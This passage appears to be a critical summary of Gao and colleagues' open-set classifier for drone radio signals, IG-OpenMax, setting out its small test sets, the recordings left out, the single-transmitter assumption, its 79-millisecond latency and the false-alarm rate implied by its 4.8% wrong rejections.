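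The radio tests are also small, with 12 to 20 known classes and at most 7 unknown ones. A receiver in a busy building could encounter far more unregistered devices. Gao and colleagues left out the medium- and long-range drone recordings because some signals were very weak or missing, and they assume that only one drone is transmitting at a time. A surveillance system would often encounter distant drones, and sometimes several at once.

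The researchers found that receiving, preparing and classifying one 3-millisecond piece of signal takes about 79 milliseconds, which they consider fast enough for monitoring. A system working through one piece after another would classify almost 13 per second. IG-OpenMax wrongly rejected about 4.8% of the known signals in the test, so if each rejection counted as an alarm, a familiar drone would cause a false alarm roughly every 1.6 seconds. A practical system would have to combine many pieces before raising an alarm, and the researchers didn't test a rule for doing so.
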